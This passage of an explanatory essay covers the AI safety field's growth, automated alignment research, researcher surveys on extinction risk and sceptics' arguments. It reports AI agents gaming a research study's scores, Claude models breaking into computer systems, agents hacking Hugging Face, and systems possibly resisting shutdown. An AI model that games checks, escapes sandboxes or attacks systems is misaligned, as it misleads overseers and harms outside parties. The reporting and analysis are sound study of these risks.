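McAleese's fitted growth rate for technical safety was 21% a year, though his two counts suggest about 26%. A commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* thought the capabilities field was growing by 30 to 40% a year. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* (Heninger, 2025), a post written for MATS, has better evidence on the companies. Heninger collected headcounts from company statements, press reports and market research firms. He found that total staff was doubling each year at OpenAI, and growing by a factor of 2.4 at Anthropic and 1.4 at Google DeepMind.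 With Epoch AI's data, which excludes figures from market research firms, the yearly factors were 1.7 for OpenAI and 3 for Anthropic.

These are growth rates for all employees, and many of the new ones work in sales. Epoch AI found that sales-related jobs rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open roles in a year, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Anthropic grew from about 2,300 people in September 2025, by Heninger's figure, to about 5,300 a year later, while the technical share of its staff fell from 61% to 56%. By a rough estimate, then, its technical workforce more than doubled, from about 1,400 to nearly 3,000. Some of those people work on safety, security or ordinary products, but capabilities staff at Anthropic have very probably grown faster than 40% a year.

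AI research as a whole has grown much more slowly. Zhang's figures for China, from under 10,000 researchers in 2015 to 52,000 in 2024, imply growth of 20% a year or slightly more. Worldwide, the number of papers counted in the same study rose by an average of 14% a year. Technical safety has probably kept up with the wider field or outgrown it, which fits the rise in safety's share of papers at the leading conferences.

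The commenter's growth rate of 30 to 40% is too high for AI research in general and too low for at least two of the leading companies. If a company doubles its staff every year while the safety field grows by 26% a year, after three years the company will be eight times as large and the safety field twice as large. The ratio of company staff to safety researchers will have quadrupled. A company cannot keep doubling for long, but a few years of doubling would matter if those are the dangerous years.

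### The genome, CERN and Apollo

Another way to judge the field's size is to compare it with the number of people it took to solve other hard problems. One reader of McAleese's 2025 post suggested a comparison with climate change, but another pointed out that the figures for "green jobs" are mostly not about research. McAleese's own list gives about 3,000 researchers for the Human Genome Project, about 3,000 on site at the physics laboratory CERN with another 15,000 collaborators elsewhere, and about 2,000 engineers and scientists for the fusion experiment ITER. The full list ranges from one person for the law of gravitation to about 400,000 full-time equivalents for the Apollo programme.

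He produced the genome, CERN and ITER figures with ChatGPT and a web search, and he gave no source for Apollo, so all of them are unverified. They also measure different things. The genome figure could be the total number of people who took part over 13 years or the number working in a typical year. The Apollo figure is so large that it must include many people who were not researchers.

McAleese concluded that a few thousand talented and focused people can make progress on a major technical problem. By that standard, the 604 technical FTEs he counted were about a fifth of what was needed, and if the field grew 26% a year, it would reach 3,000 in 2032. If 80,000 Hours is right that a few thousand people already work on the main dangers from AI, the field may already be large enough, depending on how many of them do technical work.

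The comparison is weak even if the figures are right. The genome researchers knew what a finished sequence would look like and could divide the work among about 20 centres. Alignment researchers have no agreed test for whether they have finished, which makes it much harder to divide the problem into pieces and hire people for each. The list also consists mainly of projects that succeeded. The exception, ITER, is still unfinished after 20 years. A reader replied to McAleese that having too few people would be much worse than having too many, which is a good argument for growth as long as the extra people do no harm.

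### A shortage of mentors

McAleese's list includes Newton because one person sometimes makes the advance that matters. If alignment is like that, the number of researchers is less important than who they are and what they work on. Aschenbrenner partly agreed, writing that the research itself alarmed him more than the number of researchers, because hardly anyone was working on the central problem of supervising systems more capable than people. He criticised mathematical theory as too far from real models and interpretability as unlikely to succeed in time. This was one person's view of the field in 2023, and he didn't estimate how many of the 300 researchers were doing promising work.

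A small field may still need more people, since nobody can predict who will make the major discoveries. But organisations can take in only as many newcomers as they can train. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about what the field lacked. It mainly lacked senior researchers who could supervise others. Each can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the work suffers, so organisations with money to spend still turn down promising people and hire those who need almost no supervision.

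Suppose 100 senior researchers can each supervise four juniors. The field then has room for 400 juniors, whether 500 or 5,000 apply. More applicants might raise the standard of those 400, but the number can't rise until some juniors become senior or the field gains experienced researchers from elsewhere. The number of people expected to finish research fellowships in 2026, 2,000 to 2,500, is therefore a poor guide to how fast the field can grow.

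The employers interviewed also rely heavily on recommendations from people they trust, because a bad hire would waste scarce supervision. Some found three-month fellowships too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close direction. Others wanted four-week trials that would let them screen four or five times as many candidates. At some large organisations, the obstacle was an internal limit on headcount rather than a lack of mentors.

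MATS Research describes the result as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study, and it mostly chose organisations already in the field. A professor supervising safety students in an ordinary computer science department might have described a different problem. MATS may also be biased towards growth, because it trains newcomers and depends on donors who want the field to expand. However, its finding that juniors are plentiful and mentors scarce does not obviously help a programme that trains mostly junior people.

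### Can the field grow too fast?

Rapid growth could lower the standard of research if newcomers copy existing projects without understanding why they matter. It could also help capabilities research, because people who learn to run experiments on language models in a safety fellowship gain skills that AI companies would pay for.

Ryan Kidd, answering such concerns for MATS in 2023, accepted that growing the field quickly is risky. He wrote that slower, more careful research would seem prudent if advanced AI were a long way off. But he thought there might not be much time, so MATS was trying to get many people working on different approaches at once, "as much as is prudent", within the limits of available mentors and talent. MATS had also begun advertising more widely and expected the average applicant to be somewhat weaker as a result, but it had not yet seen a large influx from the new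 channels.

Kidd's answer addresses dilution better than capabilities, because selective admission can keep standards up but can't stop a good researcher from moving to capabilities work later. He pointed to alumni who had joined alignment teams, including Anthropic's, or founded safety organisations such as Apollo Research. Those are good outcomes by MATS's standards, though someone who thinks Anthropic adds to the danger would disagree about the alumni who went there. Neither side has measured how much training safety researchers speeds up capabilities work.

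### Can AI systems do the research instead?

If AI systems can do alignment research, the field could get much more done without many more people. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) described an early attempt in April, in which AI agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic reported that the agents outperformed human researchers on this problem.

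In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which they worked on in an Anthropic fellowship. They chose ten alignment failures, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the published research, proposed training methods and tested them on a small open model. Each attempt trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. The agents shared their results and worked for up to 48 hours.

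Chen and colleagues scored a method by the share of the possible improvement it achieved on each test:

share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that went from 40% to 70% would have closed half the gap to 100%. The overall score was the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on three to five tests. If the model showed no improvement on one test, the agent's overall score was zero, however well the model did on the others.

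The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. The methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that the methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure.

For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety spent up to eight hours each contributing a total of 30 ideas on seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues warn that this is not a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On three of the seven failures, every human idea scored zero under the study's rules, so any score above zero would have beaten them.

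Anthropic's most striking figures need similar care. It reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%, but the 20% is an average over the researchers' ideas. Anthropic also says the agents' best method was 20% better than the best human one, so one researcher's untested idea closed well over half the gap.

The methods also made the models worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly harmed the model's general abilities, but their tests were too small to detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points.

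### What automation does to the headcount

Five agents working for 48 hours put in 240 hours, about six weeks of full-time work for one person. At the study's rate of $4 an hour per agent, that costs less than $1,000, not counting the training chips. A headcount would not include this work, and converting the hours into FTEs would not help much, since an agent and a researcher produce very different things in an hour.

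The agents still depended on people, who chose the failures, checked the tests and wrote most of the literature that the agents drew on. On flattery, 98% of the agents' methods were versions of one published technique. Starting the agents from a researcher's idea made no measurable difference, but all of them had read the same human research first. Chen and colleagues propose that people build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods.

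Such a division would worsen the mentor shortage before easing it. People in the MATS interviews said that senior engineers get much more out of AI tools than juniors, who often accept bad code without noticing. They expected demand for junior staff who run other people's experiments to fall within two to five years, but many researchers become senior by doing that work.

The study is much weaker evidence about aligning systems more capable than people. Its ten failures all had tests that showed the agents whether they were succeeding, and no such test exists for a deceptive plan that no human can recognise. Chen and colleagues add that some failures may appear only after an AI system has worked for days, which would slow alignment research while capabilities researchers still got quick feedback. An automated researcher might also cheat. The study's monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601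 attempts, mostly agents rerunning the same method to get a lucky score, and Chen and colleagues warn that future systems could hide it better.

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours looking for training data to align a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Opus was only slightly stronger, scoring 158 to Sonnet's 156 on an index of general capability, and had already received some alignment training. The 65% was also measured with the kind of automated audit on which Sonnet was trying to raise the score. Good scores on such audits offer limited reassurance. After Claude models broke into real computer systems, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment that severe.

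### Which shortage is real?

The ratio of 1 to 300 is a poor argument for more safety researchers, because most of the 300 are not building anything that could threaten humanity. The historical comparisons are no better until somebody checks the figures and explains why alignment should need as many people as a genome project. But there are probably too few experienced researchers who can work on systems too capable for people to supervise, and can teach others to do so, given how fast the leading companies are growing.

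The evidence for this claim is still thin, consisting of 23 interviews, rough growth rates and Aschenbrenner's impressions from 2023. No published count separates senior researchers from junior ones, or work on the hardest problems from work on failures that existing tests can measure. If the claim is right, persuading 50 experienced machine-learning researchers to change fields could help the field more than training 500 beginners. In 2023 only about a tenth of MATS's trainees had reached the postdoctoral stage, and Kidd wanted a larger share.

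## What do AI researchers and company staff say about the risk?

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers about the risk four times since 2016. In the latest survey, from December 2024, the median answer was a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. The mean was 18%. The evidence about staff at the leading AI companies is much weaker, because it comes mostly from people who chose to speak.

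### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers for its 2023 survey. They were all the people it could reach who had published at one of five AI conferences or in one leading journal, according to its *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of the 2,778 who replied.

AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of its main question about extinction. In the general version, respondents estimated how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another version covered only catastrophes that happen because people cannot control advanced AI systems, and the third covered only the next 100 years. Respondents also answered a separate question about "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)".

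| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Median chance of extinction or something similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | — | Somewhat higher than in 2023 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | About 17% | 5% on two questions, 10% on one |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% on three questions, 10% on one |
| 2024 | 2,052 | 10% | 10% on the general version |

The figures for 2024 come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and had 1,580 respondents after removing people it had invited by mistake. Of these, 1,489 answered one of the three versions of the extinction question. About 51% of them put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. AI Impacts did not publish the 2024 results until September 2026, so the answers predate nearly everything that made the subject front-page news that year.

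The median for the general version doubled between 2023 and 2024, but opinion probably moved much less, since the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. In the peer-reviewed version of the 2023 results, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that between 38% and 51% of researchers gave a chance of at least 10%, depending on the question. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and few choose 7% or 8%. The median can therefore jump from 5% to 10% when a small group of researchers changes its mind and pushes the share answering 10% or more past one half.

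The mean is higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles in 2024 were 1%, 10% and 25%, and that the top quarter of answers ranged up to 100%. Suppose five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 10%, 25% and 55%. The median is the middle answer, 10%, but the mean is 18.2%. If the highest answer were 100% instead of 55%, the mean would rise to 27.2% and the median would still be 10%.

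Hanania takes the spread as a sign that the field can't agree on anything, so an outsider has no consensus to trust. One of his readers replied that policy should be nearly the same whether the chance of extinction is 2% or 17%, because either is far too high. Both points are reasonable. Although the survey is poor evidence for any particular probability, it is good evidence that more than a few eccentrics take the possibility seriously.

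### Did the worried researchers answer more often?

About nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2024 didn't reply. If worried people are more willing to fill in a survey about the future of AI, the results exaggerate how worried the profession is.

Suppose only 25% of everyone invited would put the chance at 10% or more, compared with 51% of respondents. The share among nonrespondents would then be about 22%, since 0.1 × 51% + 0.9 × 22% ≈ 25%, so respondents would be more than twice as likely as nonrespondents to give such an answer. That is a large bias, but the response rate alone can't rule it out. The median of 10% is less robust, because it would fall below 10% if the share dropped only slightly, from 51% to below 50%.

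AI Impacts took several steps to reduce this bias. In its 2023 invitation, it described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. It also paid respondents, typically $50, and sent many reminders. 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people can have quit because of the questions about extinction.

The survey's best check on whether fear of AI drew people to take part is the answers of respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of machines smarter than humans. They are unlikely to have joined out of fear, yet their median estimate was also 5% in 2023. Only about a tenth of all respondents called the subject a particular interest.

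Some groups replied less often than others, but the resulting errors partly offset each other. Women were about two thirds as likely to reply as the average researcher, and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Researchers whose first degree was from Asia were also less likely to reply, but those who did gave higher odds of catastrophe.

These checks can't detect researchers who ignore such surveys because they think the whole subject is hype. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who had declined to take part why they did so, and only 12 answered. Two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to avoid consequences they expected from such research, such as support for slowing AI down. Twelve people are too few to estimate how common that motive is. The response rate has also fallen since AI Impacts made its main checks. AI Impacts concludes from a review of 199 surveys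 that about 10% is normal when so many people are invited, but a sample with a normal response rate can still be biased.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people attending an event at Harvard University. Before it began, they put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average, about three times the researchers' mean in 2023. The organisers had slightly changed the question and asked it more than two years later, but most of the gap is probably because the audience had come out of interest in the subject.

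### How much depends on the wording?

In 2023, the answers to the three versions of the extinction question were inconsistent as a group. The median was 5% for the general version but 10% for one of the two narrower ones. Every catastrophe that fits a narrower version also fits the general one, so the general version's median should have been at least as high. Different people answered each version, so no individual gave contradictory answers.

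The dates are even more inconsistent. AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2024 the researchers gave this a 50% chance by 2042, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey. Asked when every occupation could become fully automatable, they gave 2098. The two dates should be fairly close, since an occupation consists of tasks. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts has no clear explanation for the 56-year gap.

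Estimates of small probabilities may be especially unreliable. AI Impacts cites a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, who gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then asked for the chance of extinction in the form "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way. A 5% estimate reduced by a factor of a million would be 1 in 20 million.

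AI Impacts doubts that its respondents meant the risk was negligible. Someone who thinks so can enter 0% or 1%, and has no reason to choose 5%. People who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher odds than those who hadn't. These are good reasons to think that most respondents saw a real danger, but weaker reasons to trust the exact numbers, which AI Impacts itself treats as rough estimates.

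Public accounts of the results often misstate what the researchers were estimating. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines in January 2024 all reported some version of a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. But the survey question also included permanent disempowerment, which people might survive. AI Impacts says it doesn't know how much of the probability is for literal extinction, though it has some evidence that the share is low, since several respondents wrote in about other disasters.

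Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which opposes building superintelligence with present methods, gave a similar summary in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). He put the median view at roughly a 10% chance that AI "kills us all if we keep building it". His summary leaves out disempowerment, which makes the researchers sound more pessimistic about extinction than they may be. But he also added the condition that we keep building AI, which was not in the survey question. A researcher who expects governments to step in before a disaster might answer 10% to the original question and give a much higher figure for Scher's version. The two changes have opposite effects, and the survey does not show which matters more.

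### Is extinction their main worry?

A researcher who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe can still be more concerned about other AI risks. Portfolio reports that 83% of respondents to the 2024 survey found it substantially or extremely concerning that AI makes it easier to spread false information such as deepfakes, and 77% said the same about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Only 46% had that level of concern about a powerful AI system with badly chosen goals.

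They also disagreed about slowing down. When asked what pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. They agreed much more about safety research, with 72% wanting more or much more of it.

In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern. This appears to be the survey that AI Impacts criticises for its 4% response rate. Even if the 3% is accurate, it is consistent with AI Impacts' results, because naming a main concern is different from estimating a probability. Researchers may be more concerned about deepfakes, which already exist, than about extinction, which about half the field gives at most a 10% chance.

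Specialists in the risks of AI are also divided about priorities. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a structured way of collecting expert opinion, in which 272 participants each chose the three of 24 risks that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, while 23.5% chose concentration of power and 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities. The five-year limit probably led participants to give extinction less weight, since many people who fear it expect it later.

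In a small poll between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers who had written AI papers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4% of them found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3% found it somewhat plausible, and only 7.8% found it not at all plausible. Yet nearly half expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be fairly or very good. "Plausible" could mean 1% to one person and 40% to another, so these answers don't show whether estimates of the risk have risen since 2024.

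The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and experts about the chance of extinction, or a comparable loss of control, before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University put it at 60 to 80%, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Others called the evidence for such a catastrophe very weak, and a third group thought nobody knew enough to give a number. A mean or median leaves out people who decline to give a number, even though their answers may be the most considered.

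### Interviews inside the companies

AI Impacts' sample probably underrepresents staff at frontier developers, because it is drawn from papers published at conferences where these companies have published less and less. Interviews fill part of the gap and let researchers explain their answers.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The researchers came from universities and from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected AI agents to improve at coding and mathematics and then gradually take over AI development, but they disagreed about what would follow and how soon.

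The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that this would lead to explosive growth in AI abilities. One possible reason is that company staff see unreleased systems and know how much work AI already does for them. Another is that people who expect explosive growth are keener to work at these companies and, once there, work with colleagues who agree with them. The 25 interviews aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

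New evidence on this question came out on 5 November 2026. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that they concluded AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic redacted the most important data as proprietary, so outsiders can't check this conclusion. The finding gives some support to the company researchers in Field and colleagues' study, though a doubling of speed is far from an explosion.

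### The Palisade videos

In September 2026 Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit, began publishing video interviews with current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on frominside.ai. It had recorded 22 interviews and released 12 at launch.

Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about one half. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put it at at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high", according to *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, said the companies were racing each other "kind of blindfolded". He wouldn't predict whether the result would be a cure for cancer, the loss of every job or the death of everyone.

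Several interviewees talked about their own motives. Nanda said he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind brought up the suspicion that warnings about AI risk are marketing, and told viewers they were right to be wary of her because an AI company pays her.

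It would be a mistake to average these estimates or combine them with others from company staff. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that Irving attached no date to his 50%. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger gave odds above 10% for the next decade. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Someone could accept all three figures without contradiction because they differ in timeframe and conditions.

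Palisade acknowledges that the interviewees are not a representative sample. It found them through its own contacts, and those who agreed were mainly people with something to say. Members of safety teams are over-represented. The only interviewee from Anthropic was Jeffrey Ladish, a former employee who later led Palisade. The videos therefore can't show how common these beliefs are at any of the companies, only that some people with inside knowledge hold them sincerely enough to repeat them on camera, in some cases while still working there.

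The interviewees' views are also not entirely independent. Mother Jones describes the people who mainly fear existential risk from AI as a small world whose premises other experts strongly dispute. Friends and colleagues who have discussed the same arguments for years may reach the same conclusion, so agreement among ten of them is weaker evidence than agreement among ten strangers.

### What keeps staff from speaking?

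The same sources could also understate the concern inside the companies, because staff who speak out can lose money. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who appears in the Palisade series, left the company in 2024. OpenAI asked him to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise it. He refused, which put about $2 million of shares at risk, according to AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers at AI companies. The shares made up 85% of his family's wealth.

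After journalists exposed the terms in May 2024, OpenAI dropped them. It released most former employees from the promise and said it would not take back shares they had earned. While the terms were in force, outsiders could not tell whether a former employee was silent because she had no complaint or because she had signed.

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter known as "Right to Warn". They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns about the risks of their employers' work. They asked the companies not to punish criticism about risk, and to let staff report concerns anonymously to directors, regulators and independent experts. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline for employees' concerns. Some of the signatories were anonymous, but Nanda signed under his own name, and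 he still worked at Google DeepMind when he spoke to Palisade two years later.

*What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, published in Casey Newton's newsletter Platformer, pointed out that the letter gave few details of what the companies had done wrong. The signatories' complaint that they could not reveal confidential information would explain this, but the letter would also lack details if they had nothing specific to reveal.

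California has passed SB 53, an AI safety law with protections for whistleblowers, and members of Congress have proposed an AI Whistleblower Protection Act. AIWI thinks both address problems that Kokotajlo's case helped to expose, though it can't trace either directly to his case.

Employees describe subtler pressure too. Palisade's interviewees told Reuters that the companies celebrate people who build new models more than those who urge caution. Rosie Campbell, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said that before she left in 2024, the company was becoming more divided into separate groups and it was getting harder to influence the direction of the technology. Neither account involves a ban on speaking, but an engineer who wants a promotion may still conclude that raising concerns won't help.

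The Jerusalem Post reports that executives have tried to allay these concerns, and some now express similar ones in public. That makes it easier for staff to speak, but people still suspect their motives. Hubinger's warning came weeks before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people took it for either a public-relations blunder or deliberate fear marketing. Employees who praise the company's safety work would face the same accusation, so outsiders can dismiss whatever they say.

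### How far do these answers apply to a typical developer?

The largest group of company staff to speak under their own names signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026. Its 1,171 signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They agreed that there is "a real risk" that AI abilities will grow faster than people can understand or control, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow progress in frontier AI. The statement gives no probability and doesn't mention extinction.

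Four of the leading companies had more than 11,000 employees between them in March 2026, so the signatories would be roughly a tenth of that workforce if they all worked there. Some work elsewhere, which makes the true share smaller. But many employees are lawyers or sales staff, and the share among researchers could be much higher. People who didn't sign may have disagreed, feared for their careers or never seen the statement. Senior signatories such as Pachocki made the statement fairly safe to sign, much safer than giving a personal estimate of the chance that everyone will die.

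Beliefs about the risk probably also differ between companies. According to International Business Times, Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and Anthropic before he resigned, wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while at Anthropic the stakes were well understood. If he is right, the average from a survey of both workforces would not accurately describe either company.

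AIWI has invited employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to take an anonymous survey about raising concerns at work, and plans to publish a report. It promises not to compare or rank the companies, so staff have no reason to flatter their employers. Because the survey is anonymous, it should also attract people who would never appear in a video. But staff will again choose whether to respond, and those with a grievance have the most reason to do so. A better estimate would need a random sample of technical staff, which the companies could draw from their employment records.

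Until somebody does that, the AI Impacts surveys are the nearest substitute. The engineers who build frontier models have similar training to the conference authors surveyed, and many used to publish at the same conferences, so most of them probably don't put the risk at zero. We don't know whether their median estimate is closer to 2% or 20%, and we can infer little about it from Irving's estimate of roughly even odds or from the silence of most of his former colleagues.

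## On what grounds do developers reject the warnings?

Some of the best-known people in AI put the chance of extinction at or near zero, far below the median answers in the AI Impacts surveys. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, according to Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026). He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who are both deeply concerned. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told CBS News in September 2026 that there was a "0% chance" that the world would end in 2030, according to Financial Express' *‘Scaring people is unnecessary’*.

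In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell sorted the objections he heard from technical audiences into three kinds. Some deny that the problem is real, some accept it but see no point in working on it, and others propose an instant fix. Yampolskiy (2021) quotes this passage in *AI Risk Skepticism* and lists about 35 objections, from "superintelligence is impossible" to "we can always just turn it off". He compares some sceptics to people who deny climate change, which is too strong for doubts about superintelligence because, as he admits, nobody can yet test such a system.

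Developers who reject the warnings may deny the risk or oppose the proposed responses to it. LeCun denies the risk. Amazon didn't, but in September 2026 it declined to support an industry-wide slowdown, saying that companies could pursue progress and safety together. Reports of AI systems escaping control should trouble someone who thinks this can't happen, but someone who objects only to slowing down could believe every report and still object.

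### Is the danger too distant?

In February 2015 Andrew Ng, who had helped start Google Brain and then worked for the Chinese search company Baidu, compared preventing evil AI with fighting overpopulation on Mars. He said in Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that either might become a serious problem in hundreds of years, but that he did not know how to work on it productively now. He argued that human-level AI would need very different algorithms, because translation programs had processed far more text than any person could read and still translated much worse than people. He concluded that safety researchers could not repair a design that nobody had thought of. A year later he told Fortune (2016) that he did not object to committees on killer robots but did not want to sit on one.

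Yampolskiy replies that safety methods may take longer to develop than the AI itself, so a distant danger can be a reason to start early. Overpopulation on Mars would also happen slowly enough for everyone to see it coming, whereas AI researchers disagree by decades about when human-level systems will arrive.

Events have weakened Ng's argument. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts expect machines to outperform people at every task within decades rather than centuries, and their forecasts moved earlier between 2016 and 2024. Researchers can also now work on the problem directly, by measuring deception in working models and testing ways to reduce it.

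Ng still rejects the warnings but relies less on the argument that the danger is far off. In December 2023 he told a US Senate forum that the chance of AI causing extinction was roughly one in 10 million over a century, according to *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026). That is a million times lower than the 10% median in the 2024 survey, though the survey question was broader and had no time limit. The surveyed researchers expect human-level AI in less than a century, so such a low figure has to rest on confidence that people will stay in control of very capable systems.

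### Can present methods produce a system that wants power?

The French article *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* summarises LeCun's two reasons for his confidence. He argues that making language models larger will not bring them to human-level intelligence, and that people's wish to dominate comes from evolution, not from intelligence. If he is right, even a very intelligent machine would have only as much ambition as its designers gave it.

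He added a third reason in Seoul on 12 October 2026, as 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He said AI improves gradually across many fields, so a superhuman system can't suddenly appear and rule over people. He also said current AI mostly reproduces knowledge people have already gathered, except in mathematics and software development.

The exception is important because mathematics and software make up much of AI research. Systems good at only those two things could still speed up the search for better methods. METR's finding that help from AI had sped up development at Anthropic is some evidence of this, though it is compatible with gradual progress.

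LeCun's first reason also applies only to language models. He is trying to build something better than language models at his own company, AMI Labs. *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he was raising $1 billion for it. If he or anyone else succeeds, the limits of language models will no longer protect anybody, and his case will depend on the claim about dominance.

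That claim addresses only part of the warning, because a system with no wish to rule could still resist being switched off in order to finish its task. The evolutionary origin of human ambition doesn't show whether training will produce such systems.

LeCun told Forlini that the OpenAI agents that hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026 were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He blamed leaky and badly designed sandboxes, the sealed environments in which companies test agents. A better sandbox might well have prevented the attack. But if the agents were only doing what their operators had asked, they attacked another company without any desire for power, which is much closer to what the warnings describe than LeCun seems to allow. The incident is not evidence against his view that present systems are too weak to overpower humanity.

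### Will ordinary engineering make AI safe?

Ng now makes a more practical argument, comparing AI to aviation. People can't control aeroplanes perfectly, he said in New Delhi on 22 October 2026, but they have made flying pretty safe by repeatedly finding and fixing problems. He thinks AI is going through the same process. In NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026), he describes the Hugging Face attack as a set of engineering problems and credits OpenAI with taking the security of its agents much more seriously afterwards.

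Others in the industry agree. Huang called safety "an engineering problem, not a legal one", and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that competition and liability give companies enough reason to build safe systems, according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*. History supports the argument, since engineers made many dangerous machines safe without solving every problem in advance. People who make the argument can still accept that AI has risks, as Ng does for cybersecurity.

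The problem with Ng's comparison to aviation is that engineers must survive a failure to learn from it. A plane crash leaves wreckage to examine and other planes to fix. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) points out that if superintelligent AI does pose an existential risk, humanity probably gets only one chance to respond correctly. Aviation safety depends on law as well as engineering. Regulators certify new aircraft before they carry passengers, and independent investigators study crashes, so the comparison supports regulation more strongly than Huang or Zuckerberg might want.

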